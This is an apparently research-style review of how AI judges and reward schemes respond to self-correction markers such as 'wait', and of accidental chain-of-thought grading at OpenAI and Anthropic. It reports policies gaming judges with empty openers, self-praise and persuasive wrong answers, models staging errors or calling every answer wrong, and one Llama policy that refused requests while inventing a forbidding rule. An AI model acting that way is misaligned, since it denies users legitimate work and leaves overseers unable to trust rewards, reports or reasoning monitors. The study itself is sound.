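
The usual check on a judge, Cohen's kappa, would not have revealed this. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Against the human labels, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.64 and gpt-oss-20b scored 0.71, a small difference for judges that gave opposite trends. Kappa does not reflect when in training the errors occur, but a judge that makes more errors, or different ones, at one stage than at another will distort the trend.

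With only 60 sentences, the size of the trend in the human labels is very uncertain. The 95 percent interval for the late model runs from 4.4 to 36.0 percent. The audit shows that researchers who use a judge to track a behavior through training need human labels from both early and late stages. It doesn't show that GPT-4o or other stronger judges make the same mistake.

Kou and colleagues similarly advise anyone who reads "wait" as a sign of doubt or error to recalibrate at each checkpoint (a saved version of the model). The injected-error test makes this fairly easy because it needs only the model's text, not its activations. An overseer could plant errors in a set of solutions and measure the hit and false-alarm rates again at each new checkpoint.

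The overseer should also use the settings the model will run with. Kou and colleagues tested the final OLMo-3 RL-Zero model at two temperatures, which control how randomly it picks each token. It wrote "wait" about 12 times per 1,000 tokens at a temperature of 1.0 and 76.5 times at 0.6, while the base model's rate stayed around 5.

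## Training a model against an AI judge

OLMo-3's "wait" became more informative during training that did not reward the word. The result could differ when a language model reads the responses and supplies the reward. Several groups have trained models this way while separately recording which answers were right.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the policy, Qwen2.5-7B, stopped answering questions. It made four attempts at each of 30,000 questions. The judge, the larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each response with a reference answer and gave a reward of 1 if it found a match and 0 otherwise. During training, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence from the original policy surged. When given 5,000 new questions, the trained policy responded to 94 percent of them with only "Thought Process:" and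 to most of the others with a phrase such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90 percent of these responses correct.

The policy had learned to write "Thought process:", which signals that reasoning will follow. The phrase is not a self-correction marker because it contains no expression of doubt or claim to have checked anything.

An ordinary test of the judge would not have revealed the problem. The judge agreed closely with human graders on 500 normal responses (kappa 0.88), but normal responses almost never consist of a heading alone, so the test contained hardly any of the kind of text that training later produced.

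### Empty responses and retrained judges

Zhao and colleagues gave a range of judges ten responses that contained no answer, using questions from five benchmarks. Some responses were punctuation marks or a blank space, and others were openers such as "Solution". Every acceptance was therefore an error. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts. (When an overseer raises an alarm to signal a fault, these same errors are called misses.) The table gives the average rate over all responses and benchmarks, and the highest rate for any one response on any one benchmark.

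| Judge | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on ordinary verdicts | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with empty openers added | 0.1% | 2.9% |

The last two rows show the effect of retraining. An earlier project had trained Qwen2.5-7B on 160,000 verdicts about ordinary responses. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 examples to that data, each containing only the first sentence of a GPT-4o-mini solution and labeled as wrong. None of these sentences matched the ten test responses. Training on ordinary verdicts had already removed most of the false positives, and the added examples removed most of the rest. Agreement with human graders was 0.91 without the added examples and 0.90 with them.

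These tests used fixed responses, whereas a policy in training can keep searching for others that fool the judge. Zhao and colleagues leave the study of reflection, self-verification and backtracking cues to future work.

Asking a judge to reason before its verdict did not reliably reduce false positives. With step-by-step reasoning and a majority vote over five verdicts, the average false-positive rate fell from 66.8 to 50.9 percent for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 12.6 to 40.4 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. Removing the question from the prompt worked much better on mathematics, with Qwen2.5-72B's rate on grade-school problems falling from 87.6 percent to zero. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges sometimes solve the question themselves, match their solution to the reference answer, and output "yes" without properly comparing either with the response.

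### Wrong answers that became more convincing

A policy can also mislead a judge while still attempting every problem. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) studied self-play, in which one model writes answers, judges them without a reference answer and trains on its own verdicts. In each iteration, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school problems. Zhou paired answers the model accepted with answers it rejected, then trained it with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely. Zhou also used a hidden program to check the final answers against the correct ones, but did not use the results in training.

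The instructions told the policy to return a final answer and a short trace without reasoning at length first. This kept its accuracy low, leaving many wrong answers that training could make more convincing. The table gives the results on 1,319 test problems, averaged over three runs except for the last row, which comes from the run with the least inflation.

| | First iteration | Second iteration |
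|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepted | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Answers that were correct | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Judge–truth gap | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| Wrong answers the judge accepted | 65.1% | 90.6% |

The judge–truth gap is the judge's pass rate minus the true accuracy. It can also be written as

gap = (1 − a)·f − a·m

where

- a is the policy's accuracy;
- f is the judge's false-positive rate;
- m is the share of right answers that the judge rejects.

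In the first iteration, this is 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or 0.51. The judge was therefore far too generous even before training made the problem worse. The gap cannot exceed 1 − a, so an accurate policy leaves little room for inflation. A policy that could reason at length was right 84 percent of the time at the start, and its gap after self-play was only 0.09.

The judge became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more lenient. It accepted about 96 percent of right answers in both iterations but accepted more wrong ones in the second, so its sensitivity (d') to errors fell from about 1.4 to 0.5. The correlation between its verdicts and the truth (achievement in the lens model) fell from about 0.28 to 0.09. By the second iteration, an accepted answer was right about 21 percent of the time, hardly more often than an answer picked at random.

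A control run suggests that the judge's reward caused the inflation. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, using the same training method and problems, the gap hardly changed and accuracy rose by about 3 points.

The wrong answers also misled judges that weren't used in training. The share of wrong answers accepted rose from 76 to 92 percent for Gemma 3 12B and from 57 to 77 percent for Qwen3-14B. Even when three judges from different model families had to agree, the false-positive rate rose from 44 to 65 percent. It reached 73 percent when Zhou used their joint verdict as the reward.

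In this experiment, the policy learned to write persuasive answers. The wrong answers that the judge accepted became shorter on average and were neatly laid out, but contained arithmetic errors. Longer displays of checking therefore probably do not explain why the judge accepted them, although Zhou did not count self-correction markers. The style may depend on the model. With Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge, inflation appeared in three of five runs, and the outputs became longer in those three.

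### Committing to an answer first

When told to solve the problem itself and reject the answer if in doubt, the judge, Qwen3-4B, still accepted 71.9 percent of the policy's wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before making any comparison, and counted an acceptance only if the two answers matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2 percent, even though the judge could still see the policy's answer. On the 128 problems in this test, the number of accepted wrong answers fell from about 64 to about one.

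Suppose the policy answers 17 × 24 with 398 and shows tidy working. A judge that scores this response directly may accept it because the working looks right. If the judge first solves the problem itself and gets 408, it has to reject the response, however convincing the working is. It can accept 398 only if it miscalculates and gets 398 too.

If the judge's answer is independent of the policy's, its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate. Qwen3-4B solved 93 percent of these problems when working as a judge, so the ceiling is 7 percent. Its actual false-positive rate was 71.9 percent, so the instruction to recompute did not produce an independent check. Zhou calls this anchoring, because seeing the policy's answer biases the judge towards accepting it.

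Hiding the policy's answer until the judge had solved the problem worked equally well. On the full test set, the judge accepted about 1 percent of wrong answers and 97 percent of right ones. When this procedure supplied the reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers in three runs. The procedure prevented inflation, but the policy's accuracy stayed roughly flat.

Some of the benefit may come from letting the judge reason for longer. In the Gemma experiment, the judge that solved problems independently could use up to 2,048 tokens, while the judge that scored answers directly had 256. A control with equal limits would separate this effect from that of committing to an answer first.

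The judge also has to be able to solve the problem. Zhou tested this on programming problems by having a judge choose among 16 candidate programs. Committing to its own solution first reduced the gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 0.588 to 0.637 for a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

Solving the problem helped the judge in Zhou's procedure but may have caused errors in the judges that Zhao and colleagues tested, which made a different comparison. Zhou's judge had to compare its solution with the policy's answer, and an empty response can't match any solution.

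In lens model terms, having the judge commit to its own answer first reduces the weight of every cue in the trace, because the verdict depends only on whether the two final answers agree. A "wait" could affect the verdict only by influencing the answer the judge writes down. But this remedy is unavailable when graders rely on such cues most, such as when they grade a long proof the judge can't produce itself or an essay with no single right answer.

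### Predicting which weakness a policy will exploit

A judge may have many weaknesses, and a policy usually exploits only one or two of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether an audit before training could predict which ones. They reasoned that training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy writes it and the judge then accepts it. They call the product of these two rates "exposure". With 256 responses per training step, as in their experiments, the expected number of rewarded responses per step is

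256 × (how often the policy writes the pattern) × (how often the judge accepts it)

Before one run, they measured two patterns with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the judge.

| | A lone "{" | "Thought process:" |
|---|---|---|
| How often the policy wrote it | 2.5% | 0.7% |
| How often the judge accepted it | 69% | 86% |
| Expected rewards per step | 4.3 | 1.5 |

The lone bracket was the greater danger as measured by exposure, but an audit of the judge alone would have ranked "Thought process:" higher. The policy began to exploit the bracket at step 40, within the predicted window of steps 33 to 117.

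All the experiments trained the same policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, for 300 steps on mathematics problems, using judges that had the correct answers. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 patterns, including gibberish, bare claims of correctness and empty openers. The patterns appeared in only 19 of 174,760 responses from the original policy, too few to study, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on a mixture of its own correct answers and examples of the patterns. In three control runs without the added examples, the policy did not exploit the judges.

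Of the 36 main runs, 12 led to exploitation. The pattern exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12, but it had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 and was the policy's most frequent pattern in only 2. The planted patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, far more than a developer would be likely to include by accident. Six further runs used only two patterns, which together made up 3 to 3.8 percent of the examples. For these runs, the researchers recorded their predictions before training, and exposure again correctly predicted which pattern would be exploited first every time.

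The policy exploited the judges only on hard problems, where its initial accuracy was about 17 percent. With standardized rewards, an accepted response earns more when most of the other attempts are rejected. Early in training, judges accepted about a fifth of responses to the hard problems, so each accepted response earned about +1.9. They accepted about two thirds of responses to the easy problems, so each earned about +0.7. Text that fools the judge therefore earns a larger reward on problems the policy struggles to solve.

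When Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected a particular pattern, the policy exploited a different pattern in every run. Exposure correctly identified the new pattern in three of the four. In the two runs where they blocked the pattern the policy had originally exploited, exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later than before. Similarly, if a developer stops giving credit for "wait", the policy might switch to "let me verify".

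Exposure predicts which pattern a policy exploits first, but not which one it ends up using. In the run with the lone bracket, "Thought process:" began to spread at step 50 and had replaced the bracket by step 300. Once most responses in a group contain the same pattern, it no longer sets a response apart from the others, and a pattern that the judge accepts more often can start to replace it.

### Newer judges and reasoning openers

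Lyu and colleagues gave the same prompt to three Qwen judges of different generations and measured how often they accepted "Thought process:" as the answer to 471 mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct accepted it on 86 percent of them, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 3.2 percent and Qwen3.8-27B on 1.5 percent. Qwen3.8-27B also accepted "True" on 0.4 percent of problems but rejected all the other patterns. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B still accepted a lone bracket on 85 percent, so it was not robust to empty responses in general.

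The prompt matters as much as the model. Zhao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct accepted "Thought process:" on 24 percent of the problems in a mathematics benchmark, and on 12 percent when they left the question out of the prompt. Lyu and colleagues also left out the question but worded the prompt differently, and the model accepted it 86 percent of the time. The two studies also used different problems, but an audit still has to use the exact prompt that the judge will be given during training.

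A judge that rejects an empty opener such as "Thought process:" may still give credit for a self-correction marker such as an unnecessary "wait". To reject the opener, the judge only has to detect that the response contains no answer. A trace with the marker contains an answer, so the judge has to assess whether the word deserves any credit.

### Did the cues lose their validity?

In the earlier illustration of a grader and a trace, rewarding a cue made it less valid while the amount of real checking stayed the same. Zhou's result closely matches this, with accuracy staying near 20 percent as the judge's verdicts lost their connection with it. Zhou also applied the original, frozen judge to the new answers, and its false-positive rate rose from 65 to 89 percent on the 128-problem test. The weights this judge gave to its cues could not have changed, so the features it relied on must have become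 worse signs of a right answer, although the experiment doesn't identify them.

The collapse that Zhao and colleagues describe went further than the illustration because the policy stopped answering, so the quality of its work fell along with the value of the cue. This is clearly reward hacking under the definition that Laidlaw and colleagues use, whereas Zhou's flat accuracy does not meet that definition.

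Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tracked the decline through training more directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, each with a list of criteria for a good answer. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the judge had newly credited since the last measurement and calculated the share that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected.

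With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on scientific ones, so a new credit from this judge became a steadily less reliable sign of real improvement. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent on medical questions and between 19 and 28 percent on scientific ones, with no upward trend. Training against a judge therefore doesn't always make its verdicts less valid, at least over a run of this length.

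The policy in this experiment learned to give answers that partly met the criteria. Some covered only one of two required points, for example, and others stayed on topic without making the required claim. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted more than 53,000 wrongly credited criteria into types of failure, none of which concerns self-correction.

Even training with the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, did not guarantee better answers. When judges compared responses without the list of criteria, they preferred the original model's answers to the trained model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. GPT-OSS-120B had applied the criteria fairly well, but the criteria left out some of what makes an answer good.

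A cue that starts out valid may also be easier for a policy to exploit. Wang and colleagues gave a judge known biases and measured how often the favored feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps. They expressed this as an odds ratio, which is 1 when the feature is equally common in both and higher when it is more common in successful ones. Hacking began between steps 68 and 116 in the three runs with ratios of 0.91 to 1.09, at step 301 in a run with a ratio of 0.86, and after step 450 in the two runs with ratios near 0.55. This may be because training on real quality also reinforces features that accompany it. Six runs are few, but the pattern suggests that a model could learn to fake self-corrections sooner if they are useful at first.

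### Policies that praise their own work

Some policies have learned to state that their work is good, which is closer to a fake self-check than an empty opener is. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies for up to 1,200 steps and used gpt-oss-120b as the standard of quality. When the judges scored without reasoning, the training score rose but the gpt-oss-120b score eventually fell. Both scores rose when the judges had learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning.

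The improvement turned out to be false in a Llama 3.1 8B policy, which refused the user's request, invented a rule that forbade it, and added an assessment that its refusal was correct. Liu and colleagues found this strategy consistently in the 100 or so outputs they inspected. It also worked on GPT-4.1, which chose the policy's creative writing over Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90 percent of the time.

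The added assessment is worded as the result of a review, but it doesn't revise anything. It appears alongside a refusal and an invented rule, so the experiment can't show how much of the score was due to the assessment.

The experiments by Wang and colleagues isolate the effect of self-praise. One judge scored each response normally, and another added half a point if the response praised itself. Qwen3-4B learned to praise its own responses in both sets of tasks, though only after more than 450 steps. On a test of medical answers, the resulting model scored 36.1, compared with 47.4 for a model trained without the bonus, so rewarding self-praise appears to have displaced some real improvement. A judge may treat "wait" differently from self-praise, however, because "wait" expresses doubt rather than confidence.

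Milder forms of the same behavior appear in two 2026 papers. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* reports that a policy trained against a 3-billion-parameter judge learned to write long replies and needlessly reaffirm earlier details. These habits were less effective on Claude Opus 4.5. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a program that rewrote prompts to raise a judge's score began every explanation with a block of the judge's favored terms. The program changed only the prompt and did not train the model.

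### An experiment on self-correction markers

None of these studies isolates the effect of self-correction markers. Zhou's policy had little room to write them, and Lyu and colleagues' judges normally saw only the final boxed answer, so they could not have rewarded a "wait" earlier in the response. The other studies rewarded different features or mixed several together.

The method of Wang and colleagues could fill this gap with a different bonus. An experimenter would train copies of one model on problems with known answers, using these rewards:

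- a point for a correct answer;
- the same point, plus half a point if the trace contains a self-correction marker;
- the same point, plus half a point for a neutral word such as "next" that is about equally common at the start;
- the same point, plus a score from an ordinary judge that reads the whole trace.

The neutral word would show how much of any change comes from rewarding a word of any kind. Training against the ordinary judge would show whether a real grader produces the same effect as the artificial bonus. Before training, the experimenter would measure how much markers affect this judge's scores.

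The starting model matters because a reward can reinforce a word only when the model writes it. Many Qwen2.5 base models almost never write "wait", so a reward for the word might have nothing to reinforce within a few hundred steps. The OLMo-3 base model already writes it often, whether or not there is an error to find. Each reward would also need to be tested in several runs, since Zhou found inflation in only three of five Gemma runs under identical conditions.

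At regular intervals, the experimenter would repeat the planted-error test used on OLMo-3 and also record whether the model repairs each error. With 1,000 faulty and 1,000 sound beginnings, the standard error of a difference between two copies would be at most about 2 percentage points. That is small enough to detect a change of 5 or 6 points, ignoring variation between training runs.

If rewarding the marker makes it less valid, it should become more common in sound solutions without a matching increase in repairs. For example, the copy trained only on correct answers might end with the OLMo-3 figures, writing "wait" after 74 percent of faulty beginnings and 25 percent of sound ones. If the copy with the bonus wrote it after 95 percent of faulty beginnings and 80 percent of sound ones, the word would be more common after errors but less useful for finding them, with a sensitivity of 0.8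 instead of 1.3.

The bonus might instead lead the model to check its work more. Its repair rate would then rise above that of the copy trained only on correct answers, and rewarding the marker could be worthwhile even if many uses were empty. Higher accuracy alone would not show that the model was checking more, because better first answers could also raise accuracy.

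## Rewards for self-correcting and rewards that can see the reasoning

Developers who want models to correct themselves have usually rewarded them for replacing a wrong answer with a right one, which is harder to fake than a marker. An unnecessary "wait" earns nothing under such a reward. But a model that already has the right answer could stage an error by giving a wrong answer first and then fixing it. The re-check after a staged error counts as a corrective reflection, so comparing the answers before and after it would not reveal the staging. A probe might reveal it if it found the right answer in the model's activations from the start.

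### SCoRe and the value of a right first answer

The best-known method of this kind is SCoRe, which Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. The model answers each question twice. Before the second attempt, it receives an instruction saying that there might be an error in the first, whether or not there is one. Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on MATH problems fell from 52.6 percent on the first attempt to 41.4 percent on the second, mainly because it changed right answers to wrong ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the second answer improved both attempts, but the model learned to repeat its first answer and corrected almost no errors.

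SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. The first rewards only the second attempt and uses a KL penalty to keep first attempts close to the original model's. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement, which gives a total of

r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

where

- r₁ and r₂ are 1 if the first and second answers are right and 0 if they are wrong;
- α is the weight of the bonus, which Kumar and colleagues set to 10.

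| First answer | Second answer | Total | Total with α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 + α | 11 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 − α | −9 |

A staged error earns more than two right answers if 1 + α is greater than 2, so it pays whenever α exceeds 1.

A model can't always be sure of fixing an error, however. *Confident First, Reflective Second* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about videos, describes the incentive with two rates. One, ρ, is the share of wrong first answers that reflection repairs, and the other, δ, is the share of right first answers that it breaks. If only the final answer earns a reward, a right first answer is worth 1 − ρ − δ, so a model that is good at repairs has less reason to be right the first time. The same reasoning applied to SCoRe's total shows that a right first answer is worth

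2 − (1 + α)(ρ + δ)

more than a wrong one. For a model that repairs every error and breaks nothing, this is 1 − α, in agreement with the table. After SCoRe training, the Gemini model repaired 14.5 percent of its wrong answers on MATH and broke about 2.3 percent of its right ones. With α = 10, a right first answer was then worth only about 0.15 more than a genuine mistake. A staged error would be worth more than either, since a model that knows the answer can repair its error far more often than 14.5 percent of the time.

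SCoRe avoids this problem because Kumar and colleagues trained each attempt only on its own immediate reward. The first answer receives r₁, and the bonus affects only the second. By then r₁ is fixed, so a right second answer adds 11 more reward than a wrong one, whatever the first answer was. The bonus makes the second attempt count for more in training but gives the model no reason to get the first one wrong on purpose.

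Kumar and colleagues also tried passing a proportion γ = 0.8 of the second attempt's reward back to the first. Staging an error increases a model's total reward when γα is greater than 1. In this test α was 1, so γα was only 0.8, and the test could not show whether a model would learn to stage errors. The model went back to repeating its first answers.

The main method's results show no sign of staging. On MATH, first-answer accuracy rose from 52.6 to 60.0 percent, and second answers reached 64.4 percent. Without the bonus, first answers were equally accurate and second answers reached 62.6 percent. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, first-answer accuracy fell from 53.7 to 52.4 percent, a difference of about two tasks, while second-answer accuracy rose from 56.7 to 64.6 percent.

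### When later rewards reach the first answer

Some newer methods score the whole response at once, so the first answer shares in the reward for a later correction. *ReflexiCoder* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to write a program, review it and revise it. It used the same algorithm as R1-Zero, and part of the reward depends on how much the last program improves on the first. With the published reward weights, a response with one review earns about 2.5 if both programs pass every test, and at least 3.5 if the first fails completely and the second passes. A separate bonus for leaving a correct program alone narrows the gap, but it would have to be set above 4 to close it. The matching bonus for an improvement never exceeds 1.

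This reward appears to favor staged errors, yet the trained model's single-attempt accuracy rose by 14.5 percentage points on LiveCodeBench, a harder set of programming problems. That gain is limited evidence against staging, because the single-attempt test removed the system prompt that asks for a review. A model that had learned to stage errors only when it expected to review its work would still do well. The accuracy of the first program in responses that include a review would be better evidence.

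*RefineRL* (2026) reports similar evidence from competitive programming. Training for self-refinement substantially improved single-attempt accuracy and slightly reduced the average number of refinement rounds. If the model had been staging errors, we would not expect it to need fewer rounds. In *Confident First, Reflective Second*, rewarding the final answer turned reflection from harmful to helpful, but first-answer accuracy stayed flat. The model seems to have had little incentive to improve its first answers, which is a milder problem than making them worse.

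In the appendix to *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) describe a form of staging: degrading the first answer so that there is always something to correct. They report that this exploit "has been observed in this codebase", but don't say which reward produced it or how often it happened.

The method they recommend, Self-Disagreement, gives the model no extra reward for staging an error. The model answers a question, writes the strongest objection it can to that answer, judges whether the answer proposed in the objection is right, and then gives a final answer. A right first answer earns 1, a right final answer earns 1 and a correct judgment earns 0.4. The final answer counts double if the first answer and the objection's answer were both wrong. A model that gets both answers and the judgment right therefore earns 2.4. A model that starts with a wrong answer, correctly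 rejects a wrong objection and ends with the right answer also earns 2.4, so a staged error can at best match an honest right answer. If the objection contains the right answer, the staged error earns only 1.4.

First answers did not get worse in the reported runs. Their average accuracy over nine benchmarks rose from 53.3 to 55.6 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 27.0 to 36.9 percent for Gemma-2 9B. Copies of the models trained only for correct answers reached 54.1 and 37.0 percent, respectively.

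Abbasloo and Cheng also trained both models with their own version of SCoRe. Qwen's first answers reached 55.3 percent, but Gemma's reached only 32.9 percent and varied widely between runs. SCoRe's first stage could explain Gemma's result without any staged errors, since it holds first answers close to the original model's for half of the training. About 5 percent of Gemma's first attempts during SCoRe training were in a format that the checker couldn't read. An unreadable first answer would be an easy way to stage an error, but the results don't show whether Gemma benefited from this.

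### A model that called every answer wrong

A model can also get credit for correcting itself by saying a right answer is wrong. *PAG* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) had a model answer a question, judge its own answer and try again only if it judged the answer wrong. Right answers and accurate verdicts each earned a reward of 1, and a second attempt could also earn a bonus like SCoRe's. Normally, each step learned only from its own reward. When the researchers let later rewards count towards earlier steps, the model came to write "The answer is wrong" every time.

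The rewards explain why. If the first answer is right, calling it right earns 1 and ends the exchange. Calling it wrong earns 0 but allows a second attempt, which earns 1 if the model repeats its answer, so the total is the same. If the first answer is wrong, calling it wrong earns 1 and gives the model a chance to earn more. A model that keeps its right answers on the second attempt therefore loses nothing by always calling its first answer wrong.

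Training made the self-correction cue worthless, with a validity of zero, because the model announced an error after right and wrong answers alike. The reward came from checking answers against known solutions, so a cue can lose its validity even when no grader is impressed by it. When each step was trained only on its own reward, a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters flagged 66 percent of its wrong answers and 9 percent of its right ones, a sensitivity (d') of about 1.8.

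### Learning when to change an answer

Rewarding a model for correcting errors may not teach it to recognize when a correction is needed, even if it never stages errors. Abbasloo and Cheng tested this with 327 questions and objections from 17 challengers, including other language models, a frozen copy of the original model and the model itself. The table shows how often models kept a right answer when the objection was wrong, and how often they corrected a wrong answer when the objection was right. Treating a change of answer as an alarm gives the approximate values of d' and c.

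| | Kept a right answer | Accepted a right objection | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 53% | 84% | 1.1 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, Self-Disagreement | 89% | 53% | 1.3 | +0.6 |
| Gemma-2 9B, original | 25% | 93% | 0.8 | −1.1 |
| Gemma-2 9B, Self-Disagreement | 90% | 55% | 1.4 | +0.6 |

The original models changed their answers after most objections. After training, they needed much more evidence to change an answer (a stricter criterion) and became somewhat better at telling good objections from bad ones (discrimination). The change in criterion was larger, especially for Qwen. These figures are based on each model's own first answers, but the trained models also discriminated better when all models received the same answers and objections.

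SCoRe did not have this effect. In a separate test of Qwen3-8B, the original model abandoned a right answer on 10.3 percent of all items, the SCoRe version on 12.2 percent and the Self-Disagreement version on 1.0 percent. SCoRe's instruction to look again contains no argument, so the model had little opportunity to learn to assess one.

### Rewarding the reflection

Other methods reward the reflection, not the first answer, in one part of training. *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025) asks a model to reflect only after a checker finds that its answer failed. If the next attempt succeeds, training reinforces only the tokens of the reflection. *ScRPO* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) collects a model's wrong answers during ordinary training, returns to them later and likewise reinforces only the analysis of what went wrong. The share of these stored errors that a 7-billion-parameter model fixed rose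 from 15 percent to a peak of 32 percent.

Neither method rewards a model for making the error. But in both, the model is told that its answer was wrong, so it learns how to diagnose a known error and not when to suspect one.

*Med-REFL* (Yang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses preference training for medical questions. In the pairs meant to teach reflection, both traces contain a wrong step followed by a reflection, but in the preferred trace the reflection leads to the right answer. Since both traces contain an error, these comparisons mainly reward fixing it. A supplementary set of pairs compares correct reasoning with plausible but wrong reasoning. Yang and colleagues report that the training reduces "fake reflection" in reasoning models.

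Developers can also penalize unnecessary reflection. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (2025) penalizes refinements that are wrong or unnecessary. *M3-AD* (2026), on detecting faults in industrial products, rewards a reflection only if it fixes a wrong first verdict. It gives a large penalty for a reflection that spoils a right verdict, a smaller penalty for one that changes nothing useful, and zero for a response without reflection. This discourages empty re-checks. Taken alone, though, it also rewards a model more for fixing a wrong first verdict than for giving a right verdict without reflection. It would need another reward for the first verdict to discourage the model from staging an error and then fixing it.

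*Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) bases its reward on five principles. The first is that a reflection should not invent errors in correct steps or approve incorrect ones. A grader that applied this principle well would penalize the false alarms in the PAG experiment but not a staged error, because a staged error is really there and the reflection describes it accurately.

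*REA-RL* (2025) comes closest to rewarding the markers themselves. Its main purpose is to shorten reasoning, but its designers worried that rewarding brevity would stop models from reflecting at all. They therefore measure the density of "wait", "alternatively", "check" and "but", count closely clustered occurrences once, and penalize a response only if its density is in the lowest fifth of those in the training data. Adding markers above that level brings no further reward, which limits the incentive to overuse them. But a model can still avoid the penalty on a low-density response by adding a "wait" without checking anything.

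A common safeguard is to give bonuses for behavior only when the answer is right. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends this after a training run in which the reward kept rising at step 1,302 while accuracy fell, because the model could collect the bonuses without answering correctly. Suppose a developer applied this rule to a half-point bonus for "wait". A right answer with the word would earn 1.5, a right answer without it 1, and any wrong answer 0. The model would gain nothing by adding "wait" to a wrong answer, but it could still raise its reward by adding an empty "wait" to every right one.

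### Graders that could read the reasoning by accident

Most of these rewards depend on whether answers are right. A grader can favor the appearance of checking in a reasoning trace only if it can see the trace. DeepSeek deliberately let one of R1's reward models score the reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed doing something similar by accident.

OpenAI built a system to detect this kind of training, scanned earlier runs with it, and found that some of the language models grading its recent systems had been able to read those systems' chains of thought. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, reviewed a draft of the findings. According to its published assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the affected grader scored 1.5 percent of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. At Anthropic, the reasoning of Mythos,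 Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 was exposed in 8 percent of reinforcement-learning episodes.

OpenAI concluded that the accident probably had no substantial effect on how well its models' reasoning could be monitored. Seeing the reasoning made no easily measurable difference to the grader's scores. The monitorability measure that OpenAI described in *Monitoring Monitorability* also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. Its announcement of that work, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), explains that watching a model's reasoning can reveal misbehavior far more effectively than watching its actions and outputs alone. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant without the error and got about the same score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

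Redwood Research mostly agreed, but pointed out that a weak influence on the grader could matter in a very large training run. The tests could not rule out that reading the reasoning changed 1 percent of the grader's verdicts. In a run of ten trillion tokens, Redwood's illustrative figure, 1 percent of 1.5 percent is 1.5 billion tokens. Similarly, a grader's preference for displays of checking could be too slight to detect in its scores but still change how a model writes.

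OpenAI also ran experiments in which it graded reasoning on purpose. All but one graded the reasoning in more samples than the accident had affected in any released model, and the properties OpenAI measured did not change much. One of these properties was how confident the reasoning sounded, which is fairly close to a self-correction marker. Redwood Research found this evidence convincing for the properties tested, but noted that training may change others faster. It was most concerned about rare statements, such as a model's mention of a harmful goal, and put the chance that the accident had suppressed these at roughly 3 percent.

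None of these disclosures reports that a grader rewarded self-correction or that a model learned to fake it, but they show that a developer may not know which graders can see the reasoning. Redwood Research adds in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that a company may use a model's reasoning to start training the next one, which could pass on a distortion. OpenAI has warned that strong supervision of the reasoning can teach models to hide their intentions while they continue to misbehave.

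### Reasoning that no grader reads

Training can change a model's reasoning even when graders never see it. Redwood Research notes that rewarding a model's outputs can also affect its reasoning, and says this plausibly matters more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI. A model that learns to write "I have double-checked this" in its answers, because a grader rewards the phrase, might start to write it in its reasoning too. *Monitoring Monitorability* lists other pressures, including length penalties that compress the reasoning. Such a penalty could remove self-correction phrases whether or not they accompany real checks.

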